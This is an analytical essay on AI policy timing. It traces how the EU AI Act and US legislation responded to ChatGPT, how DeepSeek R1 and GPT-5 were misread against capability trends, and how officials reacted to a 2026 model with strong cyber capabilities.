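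| 6 December 2022 | Council's agreed position | high-risk duties in principle, with the Commission to settle the details later |
| 14 June 2023 | Parliament's position | duties for all "foundation models", and more for those that generate content |
| December 2023 | agreement between Council and Parliament | duties for all general-purpose models, and more for those that pose "systemic risk" |

The member states' ambassadors agreed on the text of the Council's position on 18 November, 12 days before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Ministers adopted it six days after the release, which makes it easy to mistake for a response. European officials had noticed general-purpose AI at least a year before most of the public did.

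They mainly saw it as a gap in a scheme built around uses. If a company built a recruitment tool on somebody else's model, it was unclear whether the company or the model's provider was responsible. The Council's text extended high-risk duties to the provider, but gave the Commission up to 18 months after the law took effect to work out how those duties would apply. Providers could also avoid them by ruling out high-risk uses in their instructions.

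### What Parliament added in 2023

The European Parliament was still working on its version of the AI Act when ChatGPT came out. It adopted that version in June 2023, six and a half months after the launch, by 499 votes to 28. The text regulated AI models regardless of what people used them for. Developers would have to assess and reduce foreseeable risks and register their models in an EU database. Developers of generative models would also have to publish a summary of the copyrighted material used in training.

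That November, France, Germany and Italy resisted binding rules for foundation models and proposed codes of conduct instead. The final law kept binding duties and divided them into two levels. All providers of general-purpose models must document them, give information to companies that build on them, respect copyright and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of models with systemic risk must also test them for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The law presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than a certain amount of computation. Drafts from before ChatGPT had no duties like these that applied to a model regardless of its use.

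The order of events doesn't prove that ChatGPT led to the new duties. Parliament would have had to address general-purpose AI anyway, because the Council's text already did. GPT-4 and a widely publicised open letter calling for a six-month pause in AI development, both released in March 2023, may also have influenced Parliament. ChatGPT's launch probably explains the breadth of the new duties better than their existence.

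### The newest rules applied first

The AI Act entered into force in August 2024. Its first eight bans took effect in February 2025, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* page. The duties for general-purpose models followed in August 2025, 32 months after ChatGPT's release and more than five years after GPT-3's first scores. The EU's AI Office gained the power to enforce those duties in August 2026, as Mills (2026) reports in *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve*.

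The high-risk rules were also due in August 2026, but the EU postponed them. Parliament approved the change that June, as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. According to Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, the rules are now due on 2 December 2027 for most high-risk uses, a delay of 16 months, and in August 2028 for others. The EU didn't postpone the duty to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system.

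So the oldest part of the law will apply last. Most of the high-risk rules will take effect more than six and a half years after the Commission proposed them, whereas the duties for general-purpose models took effect a little over two years after Parliament's vote. This is partly for practical reasons, since the high-risk rules affect far more companies, and those companies need technical standards that weren't ready. But in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), the legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and argues that Brussels bought itself time instead of fixing a law that demands too much.

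### Hearings, an order and its repeal

In May 2023, Sam Altman of OpenAI told a Senate subcommittee that the government should license the most powerful models. According to *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), the number of AI bills in Congress rose from 88 in 2022 to 181 in 2023, while state legislators introduced 191, up from about 35, and enacted 14. These figures depend on what counts as an AI bill. *Governance at a Crossroads* (Carvão, Ancheva and colleagues, 2025) analysed only 150 from the entire 2023–24 Congress.

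President Biden acted first, signing an executive order on 30 October 2023, 11 months after ChatGPT's launch. It required developers of the most powerful models to share their safety test results with the government. Because an executive order needs no vote in Congress, Biden could issue it quickly and President Trump could repeal it on his first day back in office, 20 January 2025. Since then, US policy has relied mainly on voluntary pledges and further executive orders, according to New Vision's *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers* (2026).

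Congress became active on AI again in 2026. In July a bipartisan group in the House introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would require independent audits and incident reports from the largest developers. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, found that none of the 11 had reached the House floor by mid-September. That month, more than three years after their hearing with Altman, Hawley and Blumenthal were pressing for a vote on their own AI bill following dire warnings from the industry, as Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*.

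By 4 December 2026 there were three serious proposals to regulate frontier models, but none had become law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

- **The revised FRONTIER Act**, from the Democratic representative Lori Trahan, relies on independent organisations to check models and sets no binding federal safety standards.
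- **The MONITOR Act**, from the Democratic senator Adam Schiff, also uses independent checkers, but a developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model.
- **The SAFE AI Act**, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside AI companies. It would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against other people, and would let the government limit how fast capabilities grow.

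### What officials and commentators noticed

Hatz and colleagues surveyed elected officials in US counties, cities and townships before and after ChatGPT's launch, with 524 respondents in spring 2022 and 504 a year later. Support for regulating AI rose from 56% to 74%. With samples of this size, chance alone would rarely produce a change of more than about six points.

| Group | Support in 2022 | Support in 2023 | Change |
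|---|---|---|---|
| All officials | 56% | 74% | +18 points |
| Democrats | 75% | 84% | +9 points |
| Republicans | 43% | 68% | +25 points |

The gap between the parties halved, from 32 points to 16. Officials also became more pessimistic about the long term. The share who thought AI's overall effect up to 2100 would be bad rose from 35% in 2022 to 55% a year later, while the share who thought it would be good fell from 37% to 22%. Across both surveys, 52% felt too poorly informed to make decisions about AI.

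The survey can't separate ChatGPT's effect from the effects of everything else that happened that year, as Hatz and colleagues acknowledge, and local officials don't vote on federal law. Hatz and colleagues also predict further jumps in support because advances in AI "tend to be sudden and significant". They may be right about the jumps, but the benchmark scores from 2022 suggest a different reason for them. OpenAI's models had improved little in the months before the launch, so the sudden change was mostly in the officials' awareness.

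*Setting the AI Agenda* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2024), a smaller study, looked at who led the debate in Sweden. It searched newspaper opinion pages from 2000 to October 2023 and found 318 articles that mentioned AI, 74 of which were really about it. Academics wrote 31 of these, people from companies 15 and politicians 14. Articles became markedly more frequent from January 2023, especially those about concrete, short-term risks. Politicians rarely made risk their main argument, and none of their articles focused on long-term or existential risk.

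Bruinsma and colleagues conclude that academics rather than politicians were leading the debate, but call the findings preliminary. Three readers divided up the articles to classify them, so the study can't show how often they would have agreed. Opinion pages also show little of what politicians do elsewhere, and much of the lawmaking that affects Sweden was happening in Brussels.

### Why laws come in bursts

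In the political scientist Thomas Birkland's definition, a focusing event also reveals actual or possible harm, and the public and officials learn about it at almost the same time. ChatGPT fits the timing criterion unusually well, because officials and the public could try it in the same week. It fits the harm criterion less well, because an oil spill leaves visible damage, while ChatGPT mostly made people imagine what might happen next.

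Legislators do seem to respond to public attention. Schiff (2024), in *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, compared 4.9 million tweets about AI from 2017 to 2019 with 1,477 from members of Congress. More public attention to AI in general, and to its economic side, predicted more attention from Congress afterwards, but public discussion of ethics did not. These are correlations over time, and they concern what politicians talk about rather than what they enact.

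In John Kingdon's account of policymaking, a window for new law opens when a recognised problem, an available solution and a favourable political mood come together. This explains much of the difference between how the EU and the US responded to ChatGPT. When it was released in November 2022, the EU already had a draft law, negotiators and a parliamentary committee at work, so lawmakers could add new concerns directly to the text, whereas Congress first had to decide what a law should do.

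Punctuated equilibrium, a theory that Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones developed in the 1990s, explains these bursts of legislative activity. Legislators can attend to only a few subjects at a time, and their procedures favour the status quo, so policy on most subjects barely moves for years. When attention finally shifts, a lot can change at once. The theory doesn't require a jump in the underlying problem, so it fits a steady trend in AI capability. The number of US AI bills doubled in a year, although models had been improving all along. But at the federal level, only the number of proposals jumped, and the law didn't change. The theory is also hard to test on a single case, because it doesn't predict when attention will shift.

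### Acting early and acting on evidence

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is young, governments can change its course easily but don't know what needs changing. By the time they know, the technology is so entrenched that change is slow and expensive. In April 2021 the Commission could have written rules for general-purpose models with little resistance, since few European businesses depended on them, but it didn't see the need. Most policymakers did by November 2023, but by then three of the largest member states were resisting binding rules.

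The "evidence dilemma" is similar but concerns proof of danger. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) takes the term from an international scientific report on AI safety. Governments that act on little evidence may choose measures that turn out to be useless or unnecessary, but waiting for better evidence "could leave society unprepared or even make mitigation impossible".

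California's governor, Gavin Newsom, faced this choice in September 2024, when he vetoed a safety bill for frontier models and asked for the report. The evidence grew while the report was being written. In April 2025, OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. In May, Anthropic added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it couldn't rule out that the model needed them. Newsom signed a narrower law in September 2025.

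Bommasani and colleagues suggest softening the dilemma by passing laws that produce evidence, such as rules on publishing safety information, access for outside testers and reports of harmful incidents. They also argue that evidence includes sound prediction, since we can know that a nuclear weapon would cause great harm without watching one explode. A regular capability trend also helps, because governments can plan for the level they expect in two years. It helps less if the danger depends on something the trend doesn't measure.

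### Would an earlier law have governed the wrong systems?

The European drafts support this objection. If the EU had passed the Commission's text unchanged in 2022, ChatGPT would have launched under a new law with detailed rules for recruitment software and none for the model behind a chatbot. Companies would have spent money complying, and officials might have believed they had dealt with AI.

Waiting didn't fully solve the problem. Negotiators settled the AI Act in 2023, when developers improved models mainly by using more computing power in training. Bommasani and colleagues describe how, from late 2024, developers also gained a lot by letting models compute for longer while answering. The Act's use of training computation to pick out the riskiest models suits this method less well. Some mismatch like this would have arisen at any date, so how easily legislators can correct it matters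 more than the date they choose. The Digital Omnibus took about seven months from proposal to final approval, which suggests that the EU can amend the Act fairly quickly when its governments want to.

The objection is strongest against detailed rules for particular kinds of AI system. It is weak against a duty to report serious incidents, because that duty would have been as useful for GPT-3 as for a 2026 model.

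### What 18 months of delay costs

Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect 18 months after it became law, a delay that Hashim and colleagues call its biggest problem. If a measured quantity doubles every D months, then during a delay of L months it grows by a factor of

2^(L/D).

Two estimates from around the time of the April 2026 alarm are that the length of cybersecurity tasks AI systems can complete doubles every 4.7 months or every 8 months. Over 18 months, that length would grow about 14-fold at the faster rate and about 5-fold at the slower one, so a system limited to two-hour tasks at the start would end up handling tasks of 28 hours or nine and a half hours. Over the 16 months of the EU's postponement, it would grow about 11-fold or 4-fold. Each extra month of delay adds 16% to the task length at the faster rate and 9% at the slower.

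When the European Parliament voted on the AI Act in June 2023, the leading model was GPT-4, with an estimated horizon of just under four minutes. The Act's duties for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, the same month OpenAI released GPT-5, which METR measured at two hours and 17 minutes. The horizon had grown about 35-fold in 26 months.

Harm does not necessarily grow in step with task length, because it depends on how many people attempt something dangerous, how often they succeed, how much damage each success does and how well others defend themselves. Defenders can use the better models too. Harm also depends on whether systems reach particular thresholds. Suppose a certain kind of attack requires a system with a 20-hour horizon. Starting from two hours, AI systems would reach that level in just under 16 months at the faster rate, within the delay, but only after almost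 27 months at the slower one. The delay would therefore expose people to this new kind of attack only at the faster rate.

Even then, the delay does only as much harm as the law would have prevented. Some developers already test their models and publish the results. The SAFE AI Act would also let the Commerce Secretary issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately, so the government could act on the riskiest cases before the full 18 months had passed.

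### Ignorance or interests?

Congress did not pass the laws even after officials understood what was happening, which suggests that ignorance was not the main cause of delay. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) describes how legislators reacted to the industry's warnings that September. Many expressed concern, but no bill had enough support. The House Speaker, Mike Johnson, said that the companies "can self-regulate" and that a moratorium would make the country lose its lead over China. Trump called the issue a "hoax". Several senators said that AI regulation had hardly come up at the Republicans' weekly policy lunch.

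Companies have their own interests in how AI is regulated. In October 2026 *Politico* published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, calls it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argues that it could prevent stronger regulation later. Anthropic almost certainly knew what its own models could do, so ignorance of AI progress is unlikely to explain any weakness in the bill.

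Politics also affected state AI laws before ChatGPT. The political scientist Chinnu Parinandi studied 181 state AI bills from 2018 to 2022 and discussed the results on the Niskanen Center's *Making AI policy* (2025). States were more likely to adopt AI laws when Democrats controlled the whole government, and less likely when unemployment or inflation rose. But Parinandi thinks legislators also struggled because they had very incomplete information, including about what the public wanted.

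Ignorance probably delayed AI law at first, and politics later. Between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, few legislators outside Brussels were considering rules for general-purpose models, so lobbyists had little to oppose. Since 2023, the main obstacles in Washington have been disagreements about China, the states' powers and the role of government. An earlier warning would have helped most before ChatGPT, above all in the EU, where legislators already had a draft they could amend.

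The two causes also interact, because public alarm changes which policies politicians can support. The original FRONTIER Act would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years. None of the three proposals of December 2026 would override stronger state laws, a change that Hashim and colleagues call "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable". Within four weeks of Trump's "hoax" remark, the White House had also unveiled a Super Intelligence Force, which has since given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors.

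## DeepSeek R1 and GPT-5 in 2025, two opposite misreadings

People can also notice a new model as soon as it comes out and still misjudge it. In January 2025, investors took R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, as proof that AI had suddenly become far cheaper to build. In August, many commentators took OpenAI's GPT-5 as proof that progress had stalled. Both models roughly fit existing trends.

### How close DeepSeek came

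DeepSeek released V3, an ordinary language model, on 26 December 2024, and few people outside the field paid attention. On 20 January 2025 it released R1, which is V3 trained further to reason at length before answering. DeepSeek had said that training V3 cost around $6 million, and many investors concluded that AI companies would need far fewer chips. On 27 January Nvidia, the main maker of AI chips, lost about 17% of its market value, or nearly $600 billion.

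R1 was a strong model, but it wasn't the first of its kind or the best. Epoch AI's scores show how long each DeepSeek model came after the first model from anyone that did at least as well:

| DeepSeek model | Released | ECI score | First model to score as high | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V2 | May 2024 | 124.6 | GPT-4, March 2023 | 14 months |
| V3 | December 2024 | 133.1 | o1-mini, September 2024 | 3½ months |
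| R1 | January 2025 | 139.7 | o1, December 2024 | 1 month |
| V3.2 | December 2025 | 146.5 | o3, April 2025 | 7½ months |
| V4-Pro | April 2026 | 149.2 | GPT-5, August 2025 | 8½ months |
| V4-Pro, updated | August 2026 | 155.2 | GPT-5.3 Codex, February 2026 | 6 months |

DeepSeek closed most of a 14-month gap in less than nine months, which is remarkable for one company. But R1 set no record, so it didn't change the capability trend.

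The $6 million covers only the final training run for V3, not the experiments that led up to it. Turning V3 into R1 cost only about $300,000 more, assuming each chip rents for $2 an hour. According to the company's paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), 512 chips ran for about 198 hours to train an experimental version and about 80 hours to train R1 itself, and preparing data took another 5,000 chip-hours. The total was about 147,000 chip-hours.

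### Was the low cost a surprise?

Two days after the crash, Dario Amodei argued in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that V3's cost was roughly in line with the existing decline in costs. He had an interest in this conclusion because he runs Anthropic, a competitor, and was campaigning for tighter limits on chip sales to China, but his argument is easy to check.

He guessed that the cost of training a model of a given quality falls about fourfold a year. He compared V3 with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which the company had trained 9–12 months earlier for "a few $10M's". The trend alone would make an equally good model three or four times cheaper by January. He also judged V3 to be somewhat worse than Sonnet, by an amount equivalent to halving the training budget. Taking the upper figure, the trend predicts a saving of

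4 × 2 = 8 times.

At $6 million, V3 was therefore on trend if Sonnet had cost $48 million, and behind it if Sonnet had cost less. Amodei didn't give Sonnet's exact cost, but he wrote that DeepSeek was "on-trend at best and probably not even that".

The factor of two is the weakest step. On Epoch AI's index, V3 scores three points higher than the June 2024 Sonnet and one point lower than the October update. If V3 was as good as Sonnet, the trend predicts only a fourfold saving, and DeepSeek may have beaten it by up to a factor of two, which is a six-month lead if costs fall fourfold each year. That rate is also a guess, and V3 would look more impressive if the decline were slower. None of this supports the popular claim that DeepSeek had done for $6 million what cost American companies billions. Amodei pointed out that DeepSeek reportedly owned 50,000 of Nvidia's advanced chips, worth around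 $1 billion.

He found the fall in Nvidia's shares "baffling". If training becomes cheaper, a company can train the same model for less or a better model for the same money. AI companies had consistently chosen the better model, and they did so again in 2025. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI was on track to spend about $9 billion on computing for research and development that year, up from $5 billion in 2024. In July Nvidia became the first company worth $4 trillion.

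Amodei also predicted that DeepSeek's position wouldn't last. Reasoning training was so new that small sums still bought large gains, so several companies could briefly afford to compete. He expected most of the others to fall behind as the leaders scaled it up. In the table, the gap grows from one month to more than eight before narrowing again in August 2026, which fits his prediction fairly well.

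### What was new about R1

R1's low training cost was roughly on schedule, but other things about the model were new to most people. DeepSeek published its weights, so anyone could download and run it. DeepSeek also offered R1 in a free app that showed the model's reasoning as it worked, while OpenAI's o1 showed only the final answer. Amodei suspected that the visible reasoning was one of the main causes of the attention. As with ChatGPT, the public discovered an existing capability because of a choice about the interface. OpenAI had released its first reasoning models on 12 September 2024, four and a half months before the crash.

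It also mattered that DeepSeek is Chinese. Amodei said a Chinese company had never before been the first to demonstrate an expected fall in costs. He considered this geopolitically significant, even though the fall itself was ordinary.

The investors who sold on 27 January had DeepSeek's own figures but few independent ones. METR added R1 to its time-horizon chart on 6 March, 45 days after the release, and did not add V3 until late June.

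### What officials did about DeepSeek

On the day of the crash, President Trump called R1 a wake-up call for American industry. Italy's data-protection authority blocked the app on 30 January over privacy, and Australia banned it from government devices in early February. Both measures were about who would hold users' data, so the case for them did not depend on how people had read the cost figures.

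The misreading had more effect on the argument about export controls, the American rules that limit sales of advanced chips to China. If DeepSeek had matched American models with hardly any chips, the controls looked useless. Amodei replied that DeepSeek had plenty of chips. Nvidia had probably shipped some before that type was banned in October 2023, some were weaker H20s that were still legal to sell, and some had probably been smuggled. He argued that the controls could still stop China from getting the millions of chips that later models would need.

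The Trump administration restricted the H20 in April 2025, then reversed course in July. It's hard to say how much DeepSeek influenced either decision. Transformer's *GPT-5 is no slowdown* reported that in early August, more than six months after R1's release, seven Republican senators wrote to the commerce secretary to ask about the risks of DeepSeek's models and whether the company had used restricted chips. By then DeepSeek had reportedly tried to train R1's successor on Huawei chips, with encouragement from Chinese authorities, and had gone back to Nvidia after a series of problems. That supports Amodei's view that access to American chips still mattered.

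### Why GPT-5 looked like a halt

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, 29 months after GPT-4. Altman had said he was "scared" of its capabilities and at the launch called it a "PhD-level expert", according to *OpenAI’s ChatGPT-5 Rollout Disaster Ruined My Faith in AGI*, an opinion piece in the Washington policy outlet Bloomberg Government.

The launch went badly. GPT-5 consisted of several models and a router, a program that chooses which model answers each request, and the router broke. OpenAI also withdrew its older models without warning. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* reports that complaints filled the ChatGPT forum on Reddit, some from people whose work routines had been disrupted. Within days OpenAI brought back GPT-4o, an older model that many users preferred, and Altman admitted that the company had "totally screwed up some things".

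Commentators quickly generalized from GPT-5's launch to the whole field. François Fleuret of Meta wrote, "We are seeing the plateau". A *New Scientist* headline suggested that progress was slowing, and the *Financial Times* asked whether AI was hitting a wall. *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt*, an article in the newsletter Obsolete, asked the *New Scientist* writer which benchmarks he had in mind, and he named two. On MMLU, a knowledge test, the score had risen by 42 points from GPT-3 to GPT-4, but GPT-5 added only a few more. On HumanEval, a programming test, the gains were 67 points and then 26. But GPT-5 could not have matched the earlier gains, because GPT-4 had left only 14 points to gain on MMLU and 33 on HumanEval. On SWE-bench Verified, a harder programming test, a late-2023 version of GPT-4 solved 2.8% of the problems and GPT-5 solved 65%.

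The time horizon doesn't have this ceiling, at least not at GPT-5's level. METR had its figure for GPT-5, two hours and 17 minutes, ready for the launch. Epoch AI calculates that the horizon grew 36-fold from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and 25-fold from GPT-4 to GPT-5. But the second increase took five months less, and the horizon doubled slightly faster, about every 6.2 months compared with 6.6 before.

GPT-5 was also on trend on the ECI. Epoch AI's fitted line gives 150.1 for the release date, and GPT-5 scored 150.0. This comparison is partly circular because the fit includes GPT-5 and later models. A line fitted only to the five record-setting reasoning models before GPT-5 predicts 150.5, so GPT-5 fell short by half a point, or about two weeks of progress.

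### Twenty points in six steps

The strongest model in the world scored 130 on the ECI a year before GPT-5's release and 150 on the day. These are the models that set a new record in between, with each gain worked out before rounding:

| Released | Model | ECI score | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 130.0 | – |
| September 2024 | o1-mini | 136.6 | 6.6 |
| December 2024 | o1 | 142.7 | 6.0 |
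| March 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 144.6 | 2.0 |
| April 2025 | o3 | 147.1 | 2.4 |
| June 2025 | o3-pro | 147.5 | 0.5 |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 150.0 | 2.5 |

GPT-5 beat a two-month-old record by 2.5 points, which is less than the uncertainty in a single score. The 90% interval for o3-pro runs from 146.0 to 151.3, a range that includes GPT-5's score. Someone who carefully compared GPT-5 with the best model of June could reasonably have found no difference, but the improvement over the best model of the previous August would have been hard to miss.

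The size of a typical step is the yearly rate of progress multiplied by the time between records. Since GPT-4 lost the lead in February 2024, the top model has changed 17 times, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, and the median stay at the top has been about seven weeks. At the recent rate of 14 points a year, seven weeks of progress is just under two points. If the field released only one model a year, the same rate of progress would produce 14-point steps.

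GPT-4 looked more impressive because most people compared it with the original ChatGPT, whose base model was already months old at launch. By 2025 companies were releasing models almost as soon as they had trained them, so people compared GPT-5 with rivals that were only a few weeks old.

OpenAI's model names made this worse. The newsletter Understanding AI argued that OpenAI should have given the name GPT-5 to o1, which scored 13 points higher than the previous month's version of GPT-4o. The model actually released as GPT-5 scored only three points higher than o3. If OpenAI had used the name for o1, the same research would have looked to the public like a leap in December 2024 and a modest update in August 2025.

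In May 2023 Altman told Congress that releasing models gradually gives people and institutions time to adjust. Transformer's *GPT-5’s botched launch has serious consequences* agrees that this had mostly worked, but argues that GPT-5 may have undone much of the benefit. Releasing models in small steps also gives people more occasions to conclude that nothing much has happened.

### The case for being disappointed

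Some of the disappointment was fair, and users who saw little improvement in their everyday work may have been right. Wildeford pointed out in *GPT-5* that the model failed to beat xAI's Grok 4 on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, and was roughly level with its rivals on hard science questions. METR had also just found that code from AI agents often passed automatic tests but wasn't good enough to use without changes.

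The most careful version of this view came from people who had expected progress to speed up. In Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt wrote that he had seen good arguments for expecting a time horizon of about eight hours by then. The horizon had doubled every 135 days or so in 2025, faster than the long-run average of 210, but a single jump with o3 could explain that. He lowered his probability that AI would fully automate AI research by the start of 2029 from about 25% to 15%, and his probability for 2033 only from 50% to 45%. He was responding to the whole year's results, and his revision is consistent with GPT-5 being on trend, since progress at the usual rate is evidence against a forecast of faster progress.

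However, GPT-5 was a poor test of whether bigger models still bring bigger gains. A researcher who had worked on it said that GPT-3 and GPT-4 had each used about 100 times as much computing power in their first stage of training as the previous model, but that GPT-5 had not. GPT-5 even used less computing power in training than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released that February. The company wanted a model it could offer cheaply to everyone.

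Greenblatt expected the horizon to double every 170 days from then on. At that rate it would have reached just under five hours by early February 2026, when Anthropic released Opus 4.6. METR estimated 12 hours for that model, and even the low end of its wide interval was above five. Progress also continued on the ECI, which rose less sharply, by 12.5 points in the year after GPT-5.

### What the misreading did in Washington

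Two days after the launch, David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, declared in a post that the "Doomer narratives were wrong" (reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct*, 2025). He acknowledged "strong improvement" and denied only that one model was improving itself and leaving the rest behind. The leading models were indeed close together, but this was no evidence about the speed of progress, because five companies can stay level while all of them advance quickly. Sacks nevertheless called predictions of mass job losses "as overhyped as AGI itself".

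Others in Washington went further. Dave Kasten, who campaigns on AI safety, was struck by how many were already asking what would happen "now that GPT-5 is a failure", though he disagreed that it was one. Transformer warned that officials could get a false sense of security and see less need to prepare for much more powerful AI.

It's harder to find a decision that GPT-5 changed. Officials used it as a new argument for a policy they had already chosen. Obsolete notes that Trump's decision to let Nvidia sell H20 chips to China came shortly after Sacks's post, but the government had already reversed its position in July, and a backlog of licence applications was holding up shipments when GPT-5 came out. The administration's AI Action Plan, which Sacks helped to write, also came before GPT-5. It dates from 23 July, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

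The argument didn't hold for long. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* reported that Trump signed an executive order in 2026 that set up voluntary government testing of frontier models. Sacks had led the attempts to stop it.

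## Claude Mythos Preview and the cyber alarm of April 2026

Eight months after the release of GPT-5 convinced some people in Washington that AI was stalling, the US Treasury secretary held an urgent meeting with bank chiefs about Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic believed the new model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled humans. Specialists had been measuring this ability since 2023 and had seen it improve quickly. Mythos Preview was a surprise even by their measurements, because it was probably several months ahead of the trend.

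### Ten days in April

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on Tuesday 7 April 2026 and said that it didn't plan to make the model generally available. Instead, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company gave access to 11 partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase, so that they could repair their own software before attackers had similar tools. It also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software, and offered up to $100 million of free use.

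According to the announcement, the model had taken a few weeks to find thousands of serious vulnerabilities (flaws that an attacker could use), including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Another had been in the video software FFmpeg for 16 years, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the flaw.

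The Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and the Federal Reserve chair, Jerome Powell, called the heads of Citigroup, Morgan Stanley, Bank of America, Wells Fargo and Goldman Sachs to a meeting that same Tuesday. The public learned of the meeting on Friday, from Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026). Many of the bank chiefs were already in Washington for an industry meeting. Anthropic was fighting the administration in court at the time because the Pentagon had labelled it a supply-chain risk. Some of Bloomberg's sources took Powell's presence as a sign that the meeting with the bank chiefs was about the financial system, not that dispute.

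Officials could move this fast because Anthropic had been talking to them about the model before the announcement. On Friday the Bank of Canada met Canada's main banks, and the White House economic adviser Kevin Hassett told Fox News, "There's definitely a sense of urgency." He also said Anthropic had agreed to hold back the public release until officials had "figured everything out". Anthropic's announcement mentions discussions with the government but no such agreement.

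The following week, finance ministers and central bankers came to Washington for the spring meetings of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the World Bank. Reporters disagreed about how much Mythos dominated the discussions. According to a *Financial Times* report, reprinted in The Irish Times as *Latest AI models could threaten world banking system, financial officials warn*, most policymakers had expected to discuss the conflict in the Middle East, private credit and government debt, but many now wanted to talk only about AI and the banks. Bloomberg's *Mythos AI Sparks Fear and Confusion Among Global Finance Elite* (2026) reported that the war still dominated the talks and Mythos "added a layer of dread". Either way, a subject that hardly anybody had planned to discuss was near the top of the agenda within ten days.

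Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, called it "a very serious challenge for all of us". Christine Lagarde, the president of the European Central Bank, said there was no suitable framework for governing such models. Bailey also restated the Collingridge dilemma, apparently without naming it. He said that rules that come too early may miss their target or distort the technology, and that if they come too late "things can get out of control".

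Most of the people at these meetings had never used the model. Several European regulators and executives complained that they couldn't test it, and one bank executive said it was too early to know whether Anthropic's claims were true. ChatGPT had drawn attention because anybody could try it, but this time the refusal to release the model was itself the news. The refusal also meant that outsiders had to rely heavily on a company with a commercial interest in looking far ahead, and some sceptics suspected it of exaggerating.

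### What a British institute had measured

The most useful independent figures came from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models and has tracked their cyber skills since 2023. No model could complete any of its expert-level tasks until April 2025, about a year before the alarm. AISI published its first results for Mythos Preview later in April 2026, as Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos’s offensive capabilities and limits* reported. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded on 73% of attempts at the expert tasks. Bessent and Powell had called in the banks before these results were out, so the awareness lag among senior American officials was close to zero for Mythos Preview itself.

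AISI also estimates how fast such skills are growing. Its method, described in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, resembles METR's time horizon, but the tasks are self-contained security problems and the success rate is 80%. AISI timed experts on more than a third of the tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest. Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, had a horizon of 16 minutes. AISI then fits an exponential curve to the results of the best models at each date.

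In November 2025 this gave a doubling time of eight months. In February 2026 AISI revised it to 4.7 months, counting from late 2024, when reasoning models appeared. The earlier estimate of the effects of an 18-month legislative delay used both rates.

In its revision, AISI was largely correcting its view of the past, since three months of new results can't change how fast models improved in the year before. The revision doesn't mean that progress nearly doubled in speed over one winter. If the November estimate also included slower years before 2024, part of the difference comes from the starting date.

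AISI calls the February estimate internal, and published it only after Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had both exceeded it, in an article that was online by 19 May. The article doesn't describe the November estimate as internal, so anyone outside the institute who knew a figure before April probably knew the slower one. But METR had been publishing its time horizons for software tasks all along. AISI calculates from METR's data that the 80% horizon had doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024, without counting Mythos Preview. An outsider could have calculated this rate in March and suspected that cyber skills, which depend heavily on programming, were growing at a similar rate.

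### A ruler that was too short

AISI limits models to 2.5 million tokens per task to compare old models with new ones. The limit holds back the newer models, which gain the most from working longer. In its larger simulations, AISI allows up to 100 million tokens and expects that results would still improve with more. It also uses a simple harness. Without the token limit, the best models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a horizon.

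Even with the limit, the test was nearly too easy. Its longest task takes an expert 12 hours, and only six tasks take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 always completed five of them, and always completed the sixth once AISI removed the limit. Six tasks are too few to estimate a time horizon, so the result shows that Mythos Preview was beyond the range of the test but not how far beyond. Success on eight-hour tasks looks like an enormous leap because, at the faster doubling rate, Sonnet 4.5's 16 minutes would have grown to only about 40 minutes by April, but Sonnet 4.5 may have been below the trend line when it came out.

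The trend is also uncertain because AISI has few human timings for the longest tasks, and different experts might have been faster or slower. The curve rests on a small number of models, but leaving out any one of them only moves the 4.7-month estimate to between 4.1 and 5.0 months. AISI concluded that both new models had substantially exceeded its two trends, but it couldn't yet tell whether they were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend.

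### Seven months ahead, give or take

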